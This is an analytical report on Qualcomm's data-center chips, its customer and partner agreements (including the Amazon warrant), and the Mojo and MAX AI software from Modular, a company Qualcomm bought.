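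Some models can also exceed the simple limit. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so the chip has less to read. Another method uses a small model to guess several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. Both methods also help GPUs, so they don't by themselves give Qualcomm an advantage.

### The AI250 and AI300

The AI250 has the same memory capacity, links and 140-kilowatt rack as the AI200, according to Qualcomm's *AI250*. Each server has over 6 terabytes of HBC memory, which suggests eight cards per server. Qualcomm says a server can hold a model with more than 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, 10 trillion parameters would need 5 terabytes.

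The links between cards could limit the AI250's speed. When the 70-billion-weight model is spread over eight cards and serves 100 users with conversations of 10,000 tokens, each card sends about 460 megabytes per pass, as in the Alphawave example. A full 16-lane PCIe 6 connection carries up to 128 gigabytes a second in each direction, so the exchange takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. An AI200 card needs 6.7 milliseconds to read its share of the weights and caches. An AI250 card needs less than 0.4 milliseconds, so it would spend most of its time waiting for the links. An operator could avoid the problem by running this model on one card, but the largest models don't fit on one.

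Qualcomm describes its planned AI300 as a rack in which every accelerator can reach every other in a single hop. The links will use UALink and ESUN, two open standards for joining accelerators. SemiAccurate thinks this network is almost certainly Alphawave's work, which would make it one of the clearest technical results of Qualcomm's purchase of the company. A second generation of HBC should triple the AI250's bandwidth, and Qualcomm also plans to triple the memory per rack, to roughly 129 terabytes. The AI300 will use the C1000 as its CPU, so a delay to the C1000 could delay the whole system.

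Qualcomm's schedule has already slipped. In October 2025, Converge Digest's *Qualcomm expands data center AI portfolio* gave early 2027 for the AI250's release. In June 2026, Qualcomm (2026) promised only samples in mid-2027, with AI300 samples to follow in 2028. Large sales usually begin some months after sampling, and fiscal 2027 ends in September 2027. The AI250 can therefore contribute little to that year's $5 billion data-center target, and nearly all of the revenue would have to come from the AI200, custom chips and links.

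### The C1000 server CPU

The C1000 will have more than 250 Oryon cores spread over several chiplets, with clock speeds above 5 GHz. Qualcomm plans three versions: one for ordinary cloud computing, one to feed work to accelerators, and one for AI agents. An agent needs a CPU because, besides running a model, it may search a database, run a program and open web pages, all of which are ordinary computing. If the CPU is slow, an expensive accelerator may sit idle waiting for the results.

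The C1000 will use low-power memory and support both air and liquid cooling. Its PCIe 7 links should carry more than 2 terabytes a second in total. Customers will also be able to attach HBC memory and run some models on the CPU. Qualcomm expects to start selling the chip in 2028, which Constellation Research's *Qualcomm outlines new CPU, AI accelerator roadmap, inks deal with Meta* (2026) calls "a long time in AI years". Counterpoint Research expects sales to start in the second half of that year.

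Qualcomm estimates that the C1000 will do more than twice as much work per watt as competing server CPUs that existed in 2026. AMD planned to launch its Venice CPU that year with up to 256 cores, about as many as the C1000. Nvidia's Vera, also planned for 2026, has 88 cores and a very fast link to Nvidia's GPUs. Both companies will probably have newer CPUs by the time the C1000 goes on sale.

### Qualcomm's figures and its competitors

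Qualcomm's comparisons for its accelerators have a similar weakness. It says HBC will provide six times as much bandwidth per watt as HBM, and that its systems will generate up to eight times as many tokens per watt as systems with GPUs. Footnotes describe both figures as Qualcomm's own estimates and limit the token figure to text generation on "select models". These are design targets for a product that customers can't test until 2027. The Cirrascale trials could produce the first outside measurements of the AI200, but they won't test HBC.

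Published specifications allow a rough comparison of complete racks. The Nvidia and AMD figures come from those companies' own announcements:

| Rack | Accelerator memory | Memory bandwidth | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 13.4 TB | 0.58 PB/s | On sale since 2025 |
| Qualcomm AI200 | 43 TB | 0.41 PB/s | Customer trials in November 2026 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.7 TB | 1.6 PB/s | Planned for second half of 2026 |
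| AMD Helios | 31 TB | 1.4 PB/s | Planned for second half of 2026 |
| Qualcomm AI250 | 43 TB | 7.5 PB/s | Samples in mid-2027 |

One petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes. The AI200 has the most memory of the racks planned for 2026, but less bandwidth than a rack Nvidia was already selling a year earlier. That Nvidia rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so it also has more bandwidth per watt. The AI200 will therefore have to compete on price and memory capacity, for example by attracting customers who want to keep many large models loaded in memory and can accept slower answers.

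The AI250 would have nearly five times the bandwidth of the Vera Rubin rack, so it could fall somewhat short of that figure and still be ahead. But Nvidia plans a faster version, Rubin Ultra, for 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, for 2028, and AMD plans its MI500 accelerators for 2027. If the AI250 is a year late, Qualcomm will lose part of its lead before it has sold many racks.

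## Agreements with customers and partners

Most of Qualcomm's new data-center chips are not yet on sale, so investors have had to judge the plan partly by who has agreed to use them. These agreements vary a lot in how binding they are. A purchase order commits the customer to a quantity, a price and a delivery date. A supply agreement may only set the terms for later orders, and a memorandum of understanding usually records a plan that either side can drop.

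Qualcomm has not announced a minimum purchase for any of these agreements:

| Partner | Announced | Subject | Planned start | Amount made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | May 2025 | CPUs that connect to Nvidia's GPUs | — | — |
| HUMAIN | May and October 2025 | AI200 and AI250 racks | 2026 | Target of 200 megawatts |
| Meta | June 2026 | C1000 CPUs | Second half of 2028 | — |
| Microsoft | June 2026 | High Bandwidth Compute | — | — |
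| Hugging Face | June 2026 | Running open models on Qualcomm chips | — | — |
| Amazon | September 2026 | Custom silicon and optical links | — | Up to $60 billion of purchases, in the terms of a warrant |
| SpaceX | November 2026 | Technology for mobile base stations | 2027 | Tens of thousands of sites |

### Nvidia's NVLink Fusion

NVLink is the fast link that joins Nvidia's GPUs to one another and to Nvidia's own CPUs. In May 2025 Nvidia introduced NVLink Fusion, a program that lets other companies build chips with this link, and named Qualcomm and Fujitsu as companies planning compatible CPUs. A Qualcomm CPU could send work to Nvidia GPUs without using a slower standard connection such as PCIe. Moving a 33-gigabyte KV cache between CPU and GPU takes about 260 milliseconds over a full PCIe 6 connection, but about 75 milliseconds over the link that Nvidia's own CPUs had in 2025.

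The program could help Qualcomm sell CPUs, but not its own accelerators, to the many companies that buy Nvidia GPUs. Qualcomm gave no product name or date, and its later plans rely on other links. Tony Pialis, the head of its data-center business, introduced the C1000 to investors in June 2026. He described its PCI Express links but did not mention NVLink, according to Qualcomm's (2026) transcript. The AI300 will use UALink, a standard that competes with NVLink. Qualcomm may still add NVLink to the C1000, since one version is meant to supply data to accelerators.

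### HUMAIN's 200 megawatts

HUMAIN, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, was Qualcomm's first data-center customer, according to Pialis. The two companies signed a memorandum of understanding in May 2025. In October, Qualcomm announced that HUMAIN was "targeting" 200 megawatts of AI200 and AI250 racks, starting in 2026, to sell inference in Saudi Arabia and abroad. The companies also plan to run HUMAIN's ALLaM Arabic language models on Qualcomm's hardware.

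If each rack draws 140 kilowatts, 200 megawatts would power about 1,400 racks with 80,000 accelerator cards, or somewhat fewer because cooling also uses power. Pialis told investors that "a few gigawatts" of complete Qualcomm systems could produce the $15 billion of data-center revenue that the company wants in fiscal 2029. If he meant three gigawatts, HUMAIN's 200 megawatts would bring in about $1 billion at that rate. Qualcomm's *Investor Day 2026 Business Update* (2026) put the company's expected data-center revenue for all of fiscal 2026 at $0.3 billion, less than a third of that amount.

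The main deliveries will probably come later than HUMAIN originally targeted. Qualcomm's finance chief, Akash Palkhiwala, said in June 2026 that accelerator revenue would start to grow in the second half of fiscal 2027, which begins around April 2027. He also expected HUMAIN to be "a significant portion" of that year's customer base. Qualcomm is evidently counting on the rack sales, but the only quantity it has published is still a target.

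Adobe moved some AI work to HUMAIN in August 2026, which helps Qualcomm indirectly because HUMAIN has more reason to buy racks if outside companies pay to use them. But Adobe is HUMAIN's customer, and its move doesn't show how many new racks HUMAIN has ordered.

Qualcomm has not linked HUMAIN's racks to any company it bought. It announced the 200-megawatt plan before it owned Alphawave or Modular, and the AI200 connects through ordinary PCIe and Ethernet.

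### Meta and the C1000

Qualcomm (2026) announced on 24 June 2026 that it would be "a supplier" of data-center CPUs to Meta over several generations. The C1000 "is planned to power" Meta's next servers, with production starting in the second half of 2028. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed the agreement in a recorded message to Qualcomm's investors. Neither company said how many chips Meta would buy or for how much.

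A customer that signs up two years before production can compare the finished chip with rival chips before placing large orders. Meta could also buy CPUs from Arm. ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Investor Day 2026 Data Center Announcements* (2026) notes that Meta had already appeared on stage when Arm launched its own server CPU. Qualcomm is therefore competing for Meta's orders with Arm, which licenses it the instruction set. Both CPUs run Arm software, so Meta can try the C1000 without rewriting its programs, and could switch to Arm's chip almost as easily.

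The C1000 uses technology from two companies Qualcomm bought. Its Oryon cores came from Nuvia, and Pialis credited its PCI Express links to Alphawave. He did not mention Ventana.

### Microsoft and High Bandwidth Compute

Pialis told investors that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would explain how Microsoft "will be deploying HBC within Azure data centers". Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and HBC is the High Bandwidth Compute technology planned for the AI250. In the recorded message that followed, Nadella praised HBC's cost and performance and said Microsoft looked forward to "building on that together". He did not mention a deployment in Azure, a product, a quantity or a date.

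Qualcomm's web page for the event, *Investor Day 2026* (2026), has separate press releases about Meta and Hugging Face but only a video from Microsoft. Companies usually announce a large order in writing, so Microsoft was probably still evaluating HBC. An analyst later asked whether Microsoft and HUMAIN were the two large customers behind the fiscal 2027 forecast. Palkhiwala replied that the two large customers were buying custom silicon, and he named HUMAIN, but not Microsoft, as an additional customer.

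Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said that the company had secured memory for "customer commitments" on HBC. At least one customer may therefore have made a firmer commitment than Nadella did in public, but Amon did not name any customers.

HBC appears to be Qualcomm's own work. Pialis, who came from Alphawave, said it was what had most pleasantly surprised him when he joined.

### Hugging Face and open models

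Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models, and it has more than 16 million users. Its agreement with Qualcomm is mainly about software and promotion. The companies plan an AI agent that will take a model from the site and set it up on a Qualcomm chip "with zero manual integration work". Hugging Face's inference and storage services will also support Dragonfly products, and the company will offer its paid subscription to many developers who use Qualcomm's platforms.

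To run an open speech-recognition model on an Arduino board, a developer currently has to choose a version that fits in the board's memory, convert the weights to lower-precision numbers, compile the model for the NPU and check that it still recognizes speech accurately. An agent could do most of this, but she would still have to supply recordings to show which accents and background noises matter in her product, so "zero" work is optimistic for anything beyond a quick trial.

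The Hugging Face agreement has the clearest connection to Modular. Amon said it would combine Hugging Face's developers with Qualcomm's work on Modular, across chips for everything from phones to data centers. The companies gave no date for the agent, and Hugging Face did not promise to buy a set number of chips. Qualcomm mainly gains a chance to reach developers who might otherwise never try its hardware.

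### Two custom-chip customers without names

At the same event, Pialis said Qualcomm had won custom-silicon deals with two major hyperscalers in his first six months. Palkhiwala expected each deal to bring in more than $1 billion in fiscal 2027, with revenue starting to grow in the December 2026 quarter. These looked like the firmest of the June deals because Amon said Qualcomm had secured factory capacity, which a chip about to enter mass production needs months in advance.

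Even so, when an analyst asked whether Qualcomm already had orders to cover its whole data-center target for fiscal 2027, Palkhiwala avoided a direct answer. He said the company had "high confidence in our forecast" and added, "so I'll leave it at that".

Qualcomm expected revenue much sooner than the usual two years or more, so the customers probably brought designs that were well advanced. Pialis described a service that can start late in the design process, for example by splitting a customer's design into chiplets or raising the share of chips that work. Palkhiwala expected custom silicon to have a slightly lower gross margin than Qualcomm's other products, which would fit such work.

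### What Amazon and Qualcomm agreed

On 8 September 2026 Qualcomm (2026) announced that it will work with Amazon on several generations of custom inference chips for the data centers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The two companies will also develop optical links of up to 1.6 terabits a second, and faster ones later. Qualcomm will use more of AWS's computing to design its chips, so some of the money will flow back to Amazon.

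Amazon may be one of the two unnamed customers from June, but Qualcomm has not said so. If Amazon is one of them, part of the $60 billion in the warrant's terms may cover business that Qualcomm had already included in its forecasts.

StorageReview's *Qualcomm and Amazon Sign Multi-Generation Deal for Custom AI Inference Silicon* notes that the companies did not name specific chips or delivery dates. Amazon already designs two lines of AI accelerators, Trainium and Inferentia, and StorageReview considers it an open question where Qualcomm's silicon will fit beside them. Qualcomm might supply chiplets for a future Trainium, take an Amazon design through layout and manufacturing, or build a separate chip for generating text, with HBC memory. The last option would be the most valuable to Qualcomm, because Amazon could not easily take a chip based on Qualcomm's own computing and memory designs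 to another supplier.

The optical part of the Amazon agreement is easier to trace to Alphawave. It will use Qualcomm's SerDes circuits and optical signal processors, and Pialis had told investors that the company's connectivity products came from Alphawave. He said in June that a first major hyperscaler had approved them. He also expected a new generation, with lanes of 224 gigabits a second, to enter production by the end of 2026. Eight such lanes make a 1.6-terabit link, so the timing and speed both match the agreement.

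Qualcomm's most advanced optical processor, the CO400, is suitable for linking separate data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm inks AI chip, optical networking deal with Amazon* (2026). Qualcomm plans 448-gigabit lanes for 2028, which would double the speed of an eight-lane link.

### How the warrant works

Qualcomm also gave Amazon a warrant, a right to buy newly issued shares at a fixed price. Amazon may buy up to 25 million shares at $161.26 each, according to the September 2026 news report *Qualcomm, Amazon to develop custom chips for AI data centers*. The warrant expires on 3 September 2036, according to Futurum Group's *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS*.

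Amazon can use the warrant only for shares that have vested, meaning it has met their conditions. Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented Qualcomm, lists these as "certain commercial arrangements, purchase orders, and actual purchases by Amazon". Some shares can therefore vest when the companies sign agreements, before Amazon has paid for any chips. Others vest in stages as Amazon buys up to $60 billion of Qualcomm's products.

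Amazon's warrants let it buy 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each, or about $4.03 billion in total. Headlines such as The Next Web's *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS* (2026) can give the impression that Amazon received that amount. Amazon gains only if the shares are worth more than $161.26 each when it buys them. At a share price of $200, it would pay $4.03 billion for shares worth $5 billion, a gain of about $970 million.

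| Qualcomm share price | Amazon's gain on 25 million shares | Gain as a share of $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $161.26 or less | None | 0% |
| $200 | $0.97 billion | 1.6% |
| $250 | $2.2 billion | 3.7% |
| $300 | $3.5 billion | 5.8% |

The warrant is in effect a discount that grows with Qualcomm's share price. It was worth something even on the first day, because Amazon has ten years to wait for a higher price and doesn't have to buy if the price falls. The standard option-pricing formula gives a value of about $1.5 billion if all the shares vest, assuming a starting price near $161 and typical swings of 35% a year. That is 2.5% of $60 billion. Under US accounting rules, a company that gives a customer a warrant like this subtracts the warrant's initial value from revenue as the customer makes purchases.

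Qualcomm's other shareholders would bear the cost by owning a slightly smaller part of the company. Amazon's 25 million shares would add 2.3% to the 1,070 million that Qualcomm had in early November 2026.

AMD offered far more in October 2025, when it gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares at one cent each. At a share price of $200, OpenAI would gain about $32 billion if every share vested. Amazon's purchase price is close to Qualcomm's share price at the time of the deal, so Amazon gains only if the shares rise.

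### Who bears the risk

The $60 billion is the most spending that can count toward vesting, and the companies have not announced any obligation for Amazon to spend it. It would average $6 billion a year over ten years, and the total is about 40% more than Qualcomm's revenue in fiscal 2026.

Suppose Amazon buys only $6 billion of products over the whole period. If the shares vested in proportion to its purchases and Qualcomm's stock traded at $200, Amazon would gain $97 million instead of $970 million. Qualcomm would miss out on $54 billion of possible sales, and might also have spent heavily on engineers, factory capacity and memory for chips that no other customer can use.

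Qualcomm therefore bears most of the risk that the orders don't come. A warrant rewards orders but leaves the customer free to buy elsewhere, as Alphawave's write-down on its own customer warrants suggests. Customers often pay engineering fees while a supplier designs a custom chip, which could cover part of the cost, but the companies have not published those terms. Amazon's main risk is that Qualcomm's chip arrives late, which could leave Amazon with buildings and electricity but too little hardware to use them, though it could install more of its own Trainium chips.

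According to the September news report, some investors worry about chipmakers that offer shares in return for orders, since such offers can make demand look stronger than it is. That concern is fairly weak here because a discount of 1.6%, or even 5.8%, is too small to make Amazon fill its data centers with slow or inefficient chips, though it could tip the decision between two similar suppliers. Large orders from Amazon would therefore be good evidence that Qualcomm's products are competitive.

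Investors seemed to think the deal was worth the cost. Qualcomm's shares rose more than 7% in early trading after the announcement. At $161.26 a share, the company is worth about $173 billion, so a 7% rise adds about $12 billion, or eight times the estimated value of the warrant. Investors were pricing in a lot of future business from the customer, although it had not publicly committed to a minimum.

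### The EU memorandum and the SpaceX network

Qualcomm is also one of three chipmakers that signed memoranda to supply the European Union's AI gigafactories, which are very large planned data centers. The Next Web reports that the program has only about €1 billion in committed funding, so Qualcomm can't expect much revenue from it soon.

SpaceX has more definite plans, but they are for a mobile network and have little to do with AI data centers. Jewett (2026) reports in *SpaceX Strikes Deal with Qualcomm for Terrestrial Component of Starlink Mobile Network* that SpaceX chose Qualcomm on 4 November 2026 to provide base stations for Starlink Mobile, a planned American phone service that will combine satellites with ground equipment. Ground stations can serve crowded places much better than satellites, because a satellite beam covers a wide area and many phones have to share its capacity. Satellite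 signals are also weak inside buildings.

Qualcomm will supply SpaceX with radio chips, accelerators for processing the signals, and software that turns data into radio signals and back (Tomás, 2026, *Qualcomm details SpaceX deal, sees revenue contribution from 2027*). Qualcomm will also supply massive MIMO technology, which uses many small antennas to aim separate signals at different phones. SpaceX plans to start installing the equipment in 2027 and to build tens of thousands of sites over the life of the agreement (Hsiao, 2026, *Qualcomm wins Starlink Mobile infrastructure deal as SpaceX advances terrestrial network*).

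The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to InternetUA's *SpaceX уклала угоду з Qualcomm для мобільної мережі у США* (2026), citing CNBC. If, hypothetically, each of 30,000 sites used $20,000 of Qualcomm technology, the deal would bring in $600 million over several years, which would be useful income but small compared with the possible Amazon orders.

The SpaceX agreement draws on Qualcomm's long experience with mobile networks, and none of these reports connects it with a company Qualcomm bought. Durga Malladi, a Qualcomm executive, said the agreement could lay the groundwork for 6G networks built around AI, but the network SpaceX will start building in 2027 will use 5G.

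## What Modular's software does

Most of these agreements depend on customers' AI models running well on Qualcomm's hardware, which requires kernels tuned for each chip. A new chip maker has to write these kernels before its first customer can run a popular model, and it needs more whenever researchers change how models work. The kernels Modular has published run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, according to its *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* (2026).

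Modular tries to reduce this work with three products. *The Modular Platform*, by the company's chief scientist (Dakkak, 2026), presents them as layers. Mojo is a programming language for writing kernels. MAX turns a whole model into a program for a particular chip and runs it. Modular Cloud is an online service that runs models on MAX for paying customers.

### The compilers behind Mojo

Chris Lattner and Tim Davis, two former Google engineers, founded Modular in 2022, according to FOSS Force (2026). Lattner had already created Apple's Swift programming language and LLVM, a set of compiler components that much of the software industry uses. Davis had worked at Google Brain, an AI research group.

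LLVM solved an older version of the same problem. If five programming languages each need a compiler for four types of chip, engineers have to write 20. With LLVM, they write five programs that translate the languages into a common intermediate code, and four that translate this code into instructions for the chips. A new chip then needs only one new program, called a back end, which all five languages can use.

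LLVM's intermediate code works well for ordinary processors but is too detailed for AI chips. It describes a matrix multiplication as loops that load, multiply and add individual numbers or short rows of them. A compiler that starts from those loops can't easily identify them as a matrix multiplication, which an AI chip may have a special circuit for.

While at Google, Lattner helped start a second project, MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation). MLIR lets a compiler keep "multiply these two matrices" as a single command while it decides how to divide the work, then break it into smaller commands. LLVM can still do the last step. *Mojo* (Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee, describes the Mojo language as the first based entirely on MLIR.

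### From a model to machine code

A developer describes a model to MAX in Python, using building blocks similar to PyTorch's. MAX already includes many popular open models. A company with an unusual PyTorch model has to rewrite the model's description for MAX, but it can keep the trained weights.

MAX converts the description into a graph of the model's operations and the results each one needs. The graph covers the whole model, so the compiler can look for operations to merge. Modular's *MAX v26.5* gives an example from the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones. One operation rescales a token's numbers to a standard size, and the next adjusts them according to the token's position in the text. MAX can now do both in one kernel.

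For a prompt of 2,000 tokens with 8,192 two-byte numbers each, this step handles 33 megabytes of data. Two separate kernels would each read and write all of it, moving 131 megabytes in total. The merged kernel reads and writes the data once, which halves the traffic. The chip also starts one kernel instead of two.

The compiler then picks a Mojo kernel for each remaining operation, adapts it to the chip and produces machine code. This can take several minutes. For one model with 4 billion weights that handles text and images, Modular cut compiling and loading time from 614 seconds to 428. MAX can save the compiled model, so an operator doesn't have to repeat all the work each time a server starts.

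### One matrix multiplication on two chips

The most important kernel is matrix multiplication. Two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of two-byte numbers together fill 67 megabytes. Multiplying them produces 16.8 million results, each combining a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. If the chip fetched the row and column from its main memory for each result, it would read 275 gigabytes in total.

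A good kernel avoids this by calculating the results in square blocks, called tiles. For a tile of 128 × 128 results, it brings 128 rows and 128 columns into the chip's fast memory, a slice at a time, and uses each number 128 times. The total falls to 2.1 gigabytes. Tiles of 256 × 256 would halve that, but they need more fast memory for the running totals.

The best tile size therefore depends on the chip. So does the vector width, which is how many numbers the chip can process with one instruction. Here are suitable settings for two hypothetical chips:

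| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory per core | 96 KB | 512 KB |
| Tile size | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 |
| Fast memory the tile needs | 80 KB | 288 KB |
| Vector width | 16 numbers | 64 numbers |
| Instructions to process one row of a tile | 8 | 4 |
| Data read from main memory | 2.1 GB | 1.1 GB |

Chip B's tile would not fit in chip A's fast memory. Chip A's tile would work on chip B, but would make it read twice as much data as necessary.

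In Mojo, a developer can write the loops of this kernel once, using names such as "tile size" and "vector width" in place of numbers. The compiler fills in the values for each chip and produces two different programs. A row on chip A is known to take exactly eight instructions, so the compiler can write out all eight instead of producing a loop that checks after each one whether it has finished. It can also set in advance where every piece of data will go.

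However, the developer has to settle these details before the program runs. Godoy and colleagues point out that many scientific programs learn the size of their data only while running. Language models have a milder form of this problem, because the number of users changes from moment to moment. Engineers usually keep the tile size fixed and write extra code for tiles that the data only partly fills.

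Changing a few numbers in a kernel is enough to move it to another chip only if the two chips work in much the same way. If one has a special matrix circuit that needs its data in an unusual order, an engineer has to write another version of the central part of the kernel. Mojo lets both versions share the surrounding code, but the engineer still has to understand the new chip.

### Serving many users, and Modular Cloud

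Once a model is compiled, MAX's server program receives users' requests and groups them. The simplest method starts a group together and waits until every answer is complete before starting the next. If four answers have 50, 60, 70 and 500 tokens, the chip runs the model 500 times with room for four requests each time, but uses only 34% of those 2,000 places.

Modular's MAX 25.2 added in-flight batching, which lets a new request join the batch as soon as another finishes. It also added chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces. The server can process one piece of a 100,000-token document, produce the next token for everyone else, and return to the document. Without chunked prefill, one long prompt could freeze all the other answers for several seconds.

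Customers who don't want to run these servers themselves can use Modular Cloud, which opened to the public on 18 August 2026. They can share a model with other customers and pay per token, or reserve machines for themselves. A program written for OpenAI's service needs only a new web address to use Modular's.

Modular's best-known customer is MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. *ModCon 2026* (2026), an announcement from Modular's developer conference, puts MiniMax's traffic at billions of tokens per minute. One billion a minute is about 17 million a second, so the count probably includes users' prompts, which often repeat text the server has already processed. Even so, this is a large commercial deployment and good evidence that MAX works outside a laboratory.

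### Which chips it supports

In August 2026 Modular's *Packages*, its installation guide, separated the GPUs that the company tests for serving models from those that it only knows to work for development. The guide did not include the accelerators from Amazon, Google and Qualcomm that Modular announced the same month:

| Chips | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Tested for serving |
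| AMD MI300X, MI325X and MI355X | Tested for serving |
| Nvidia H100, H200, A100 and many others, including Jetson boards for edge devices | Known to work for development |
| AMD MI250X and many Radeon GPUs | Known to work for development |
| Apple M1 to M5 | Runs some models |
| Most CPUs in current PCs and servers | Supported |
| Amazon Trainium and Google TPU | Announced, not yet in production |
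| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | Runs a modern language model, not yet in production |
| Qualcomm AI200 | Runs GPT-2, a small model from 2019 |

Modular's support for Qualcomm's data-center accelerators is at an early stage. In *Modular and Qualcomm*, an August 2026 engineering report, Reyes, Handa and colleagues state that Mojo's compiler works on the AI200 and that the team was still checking and tuning the rest of the software. They expect support for the AI250 and AI300 to follow.

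Neither the installation guide nor Modular's list of newly supported accelerators includes the NPUs in Qualcomm's phones, PCs and edge devices. ServeTheHome's conference report, *Qualcomm Modular Open-Sourced at ModCon 2026* (2026), describes running models on a Snapdragon machine as part of Modular's "vision". Modular could reuse some of its work, because the Cloud AI 100 and the phone NPUs both belong to Qualcomm's Hexagon family. But in August, a developer could not expect to use MAX to run a model on the NPU in one of Qualcomm's new Arduino boards, while Nvidia's competing Jetson boards were already on the compatible list.

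Modular published the source code for more of MAX in October. It mentioned support for CPUs and GPUs in that release, but not for NPUs.

### What is open source

Mojo is now fully open source. Modular released its standard library in 2024 and the compiler and other tools on 18 August 2026, under the Apache 2.0 license with extra permissions that LLVM also uses. Anyone may copy, change and sell the software, so a competing chip maker that stopped trusting Qualcomm could continue developing its own version. Version 1.0 came out a week before the compiler's release, with a promise that later versions would not break existing code. Mojo had reached version 1.2 by late October, according to OpenNET's *Релиз языка программирования Mojo 1.2 и публикация кода движка MAX Framework* (2026).

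MAX is only partly open source. Its kernels use the Apache license, and Modular opened its model descriptions and serving software in 2025. The graph compiler, the runtime (the part that runs compiled models) and the code for each type of hardware have been available since 22 October 2026 under a separate MAX License. Modular's *MAX is now source available and open to everyone* says developers may change the code and sell products based on it without paying fees. But the company calls it "source available" instead of open source, and designed the license partly to discourage incompatible versions.

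That worry is reasonable, because MAX would lose much of its value if each chip maker developed a version that couldn't run the others' models. But the license also leaves Qualcomm, as Modular's owner, with more control over MAX than over Mojo. In August Modular was not yet accepting outside changes to the Mojo compiler, though it hoped to start by the end of the year. It is accepting bug fixes for MAX first. Competitors can read and adapt the code, but Modular's employees still decide what goes into the official version.

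### An outside test of Mojo's speed

Godoy and colleagues carried out the most useful outside test of Mojo. They rewrote four scientific programs in Mojo and ran the same code on an Nvidia H100 and an AMD MI300A. They compared it with versions in CUDA for the Nvidia chip and in HIP, AMD's similar language, for the AMD chip. They ran the programs at least 100 times, discarded the first step of each test and did not specially tune the Mojo code.

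The programs strain a chip in different ways. Two of them mostly wait for data from memory, and the other two are limited mainly by arithmetic. This table gives Mojo's speed as a percentage of the chip maker's own language:

| Program | Main limit | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point stencil: how heat or a substance spreads through a grid | Memory | 82–87% | 100% |
| BabelStream: copying, adding and scaling long lists | Memory | 101–102% | 100% |
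| BabelStream: multiplying two lists and adding up the results | Memory | 78% | 100% |
| miniBUDE: how a drug molecule fits a protein | Arithmetic | 59–82% | 38% |
| Hartree–Fock: electrons in up to 256 helium atoms | Arithmetic, shared totals | 233–252% | Less than 1% |
| Hartree–Fock: 1,024 atoms, in more detail | Arithmetic, shared totals | 2% | — |

Mojo did well in tests limited by memory, matching HIP in all of them and coming within about a fifth of CUDA. In the stencil program, the Mojo version used more of the GPU's registers, which hold the values being computed, and used the fast memory less efficiently. Modular could probably fix this in the compiler.

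Mojo performed much worse on arithmetic. It had no "fast math" option, which lets a compiler calculate faster but slightly less exactly. The lack of this option explains part of the gap in miniBUDE, but on the AMD chip Mojo was still slower when HIP ran without fast math. In Hartree–Fock, many parts of the program have to update the same totals without overwriting one another's changes. On the AMD chip, the 256-atom calculation took 0.18 seconds in HIP and 25 seconds in Mojo, but on the Nvidia chip Mojo was 2.5 times as fast as CUDA.

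The study's combined score of 0.92 for Hartree–Fock suggests nearly equal speed, but Godoy and colleagues warn that this score can mislead because very good and very bad results cancel out.

The memory results are encouraging for language models, since memory speed usually limits text generation. But none of the four programs tests the large matrix multiplications or the special matrix circuits that AI models use. The study also dates from 2025, only months after Mojo gained support for AMD's MI300 chips, and Mojo may be much better now. Still, the study shows that Mojo code can run correctly on two makers' chips but very slowly on one of them.

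### Modular's own figures

Modular advertises inference up to four times as fast as with torch.compile, PyTorch's built-in compiler, and a runtime under 700 megabytes, compared with more than 7 gigabytes for some alternatives. The smaller size helps operators who often start new servers. The speed figure is a best case, and large operators normally use a specialized serving program such as vLLM, which would be a more demanding comparison than torch.compile.

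In September 2025 Modular reported that in early tests MAX on AMD's MI355X could outperform vLLM on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The chip and the software both differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from MAX. It is more useful to a customer choosing between two complete systems, if the model and prices are similar to the customer's own.

Modular also cites rankings by others. For several months before Modular Cloud opened, it served models under the name ModelRun through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many providers. Modular says it ranked at or near the top for speed on OpenRouter, and that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found similar results. These rankings are better evidence than a laboratory test because they measure a live service, but they also depend on which chips a provider uses and how many users share them.

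### CUDA, ROCm, Triton and vLLM

Modular competes with several kinds of software, including Nvidia's CUDA and ROCm, AMD's open-source equivalent for its own GPUs. NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) describes CUDA as far more mature than Modular's software, and ROCm as improving but still uneven compared with CUDA. Neither Nvidia nor AMD has much reason to tune its software for a competitor's chips.

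Modular replaces only part of this software. MAX has its own kernels and does not need CUDA's libraries, but it still needs Nvidia's driver, the program through which an operating system controls a GPU. On AMD's MI355X, it needs a recent version of ROCm. AMD seems to regard Modular as a partner, since an AMD executive appeared at the August conference after Qualcomm had bought Modular.

Mojo's closest rival is Triton, an open-source language developed by OpenAI for writing kernels in a form of Python. A Triton programmer describes operations on whole tiles of numbers, and the compiler determines how to use the chip's fast memory and matrix circuits. PyTorch's compiler produces Triton code for many merged operations, and vLLM uses hand-written Triton kernels for some of its most demanding work, according to *Xe-Forge* (2026). Many developers who use PyTorch or vLLM therefore already run Triton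 code without having chosen it.

Triton can also be both fast and portable. *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) tested a Triton kernel for models that use only some of their weights for each token. On the small batches of requests typical of inference, it ran at 89–131% of the speed of a specialized CUDA program, and the same code worked on Nvidia's A100 and AMD's MI300X. Meta has adapted Triton to its own accelerator, MTIA. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that the number of model types using Triton on MTIA tripled in three months.

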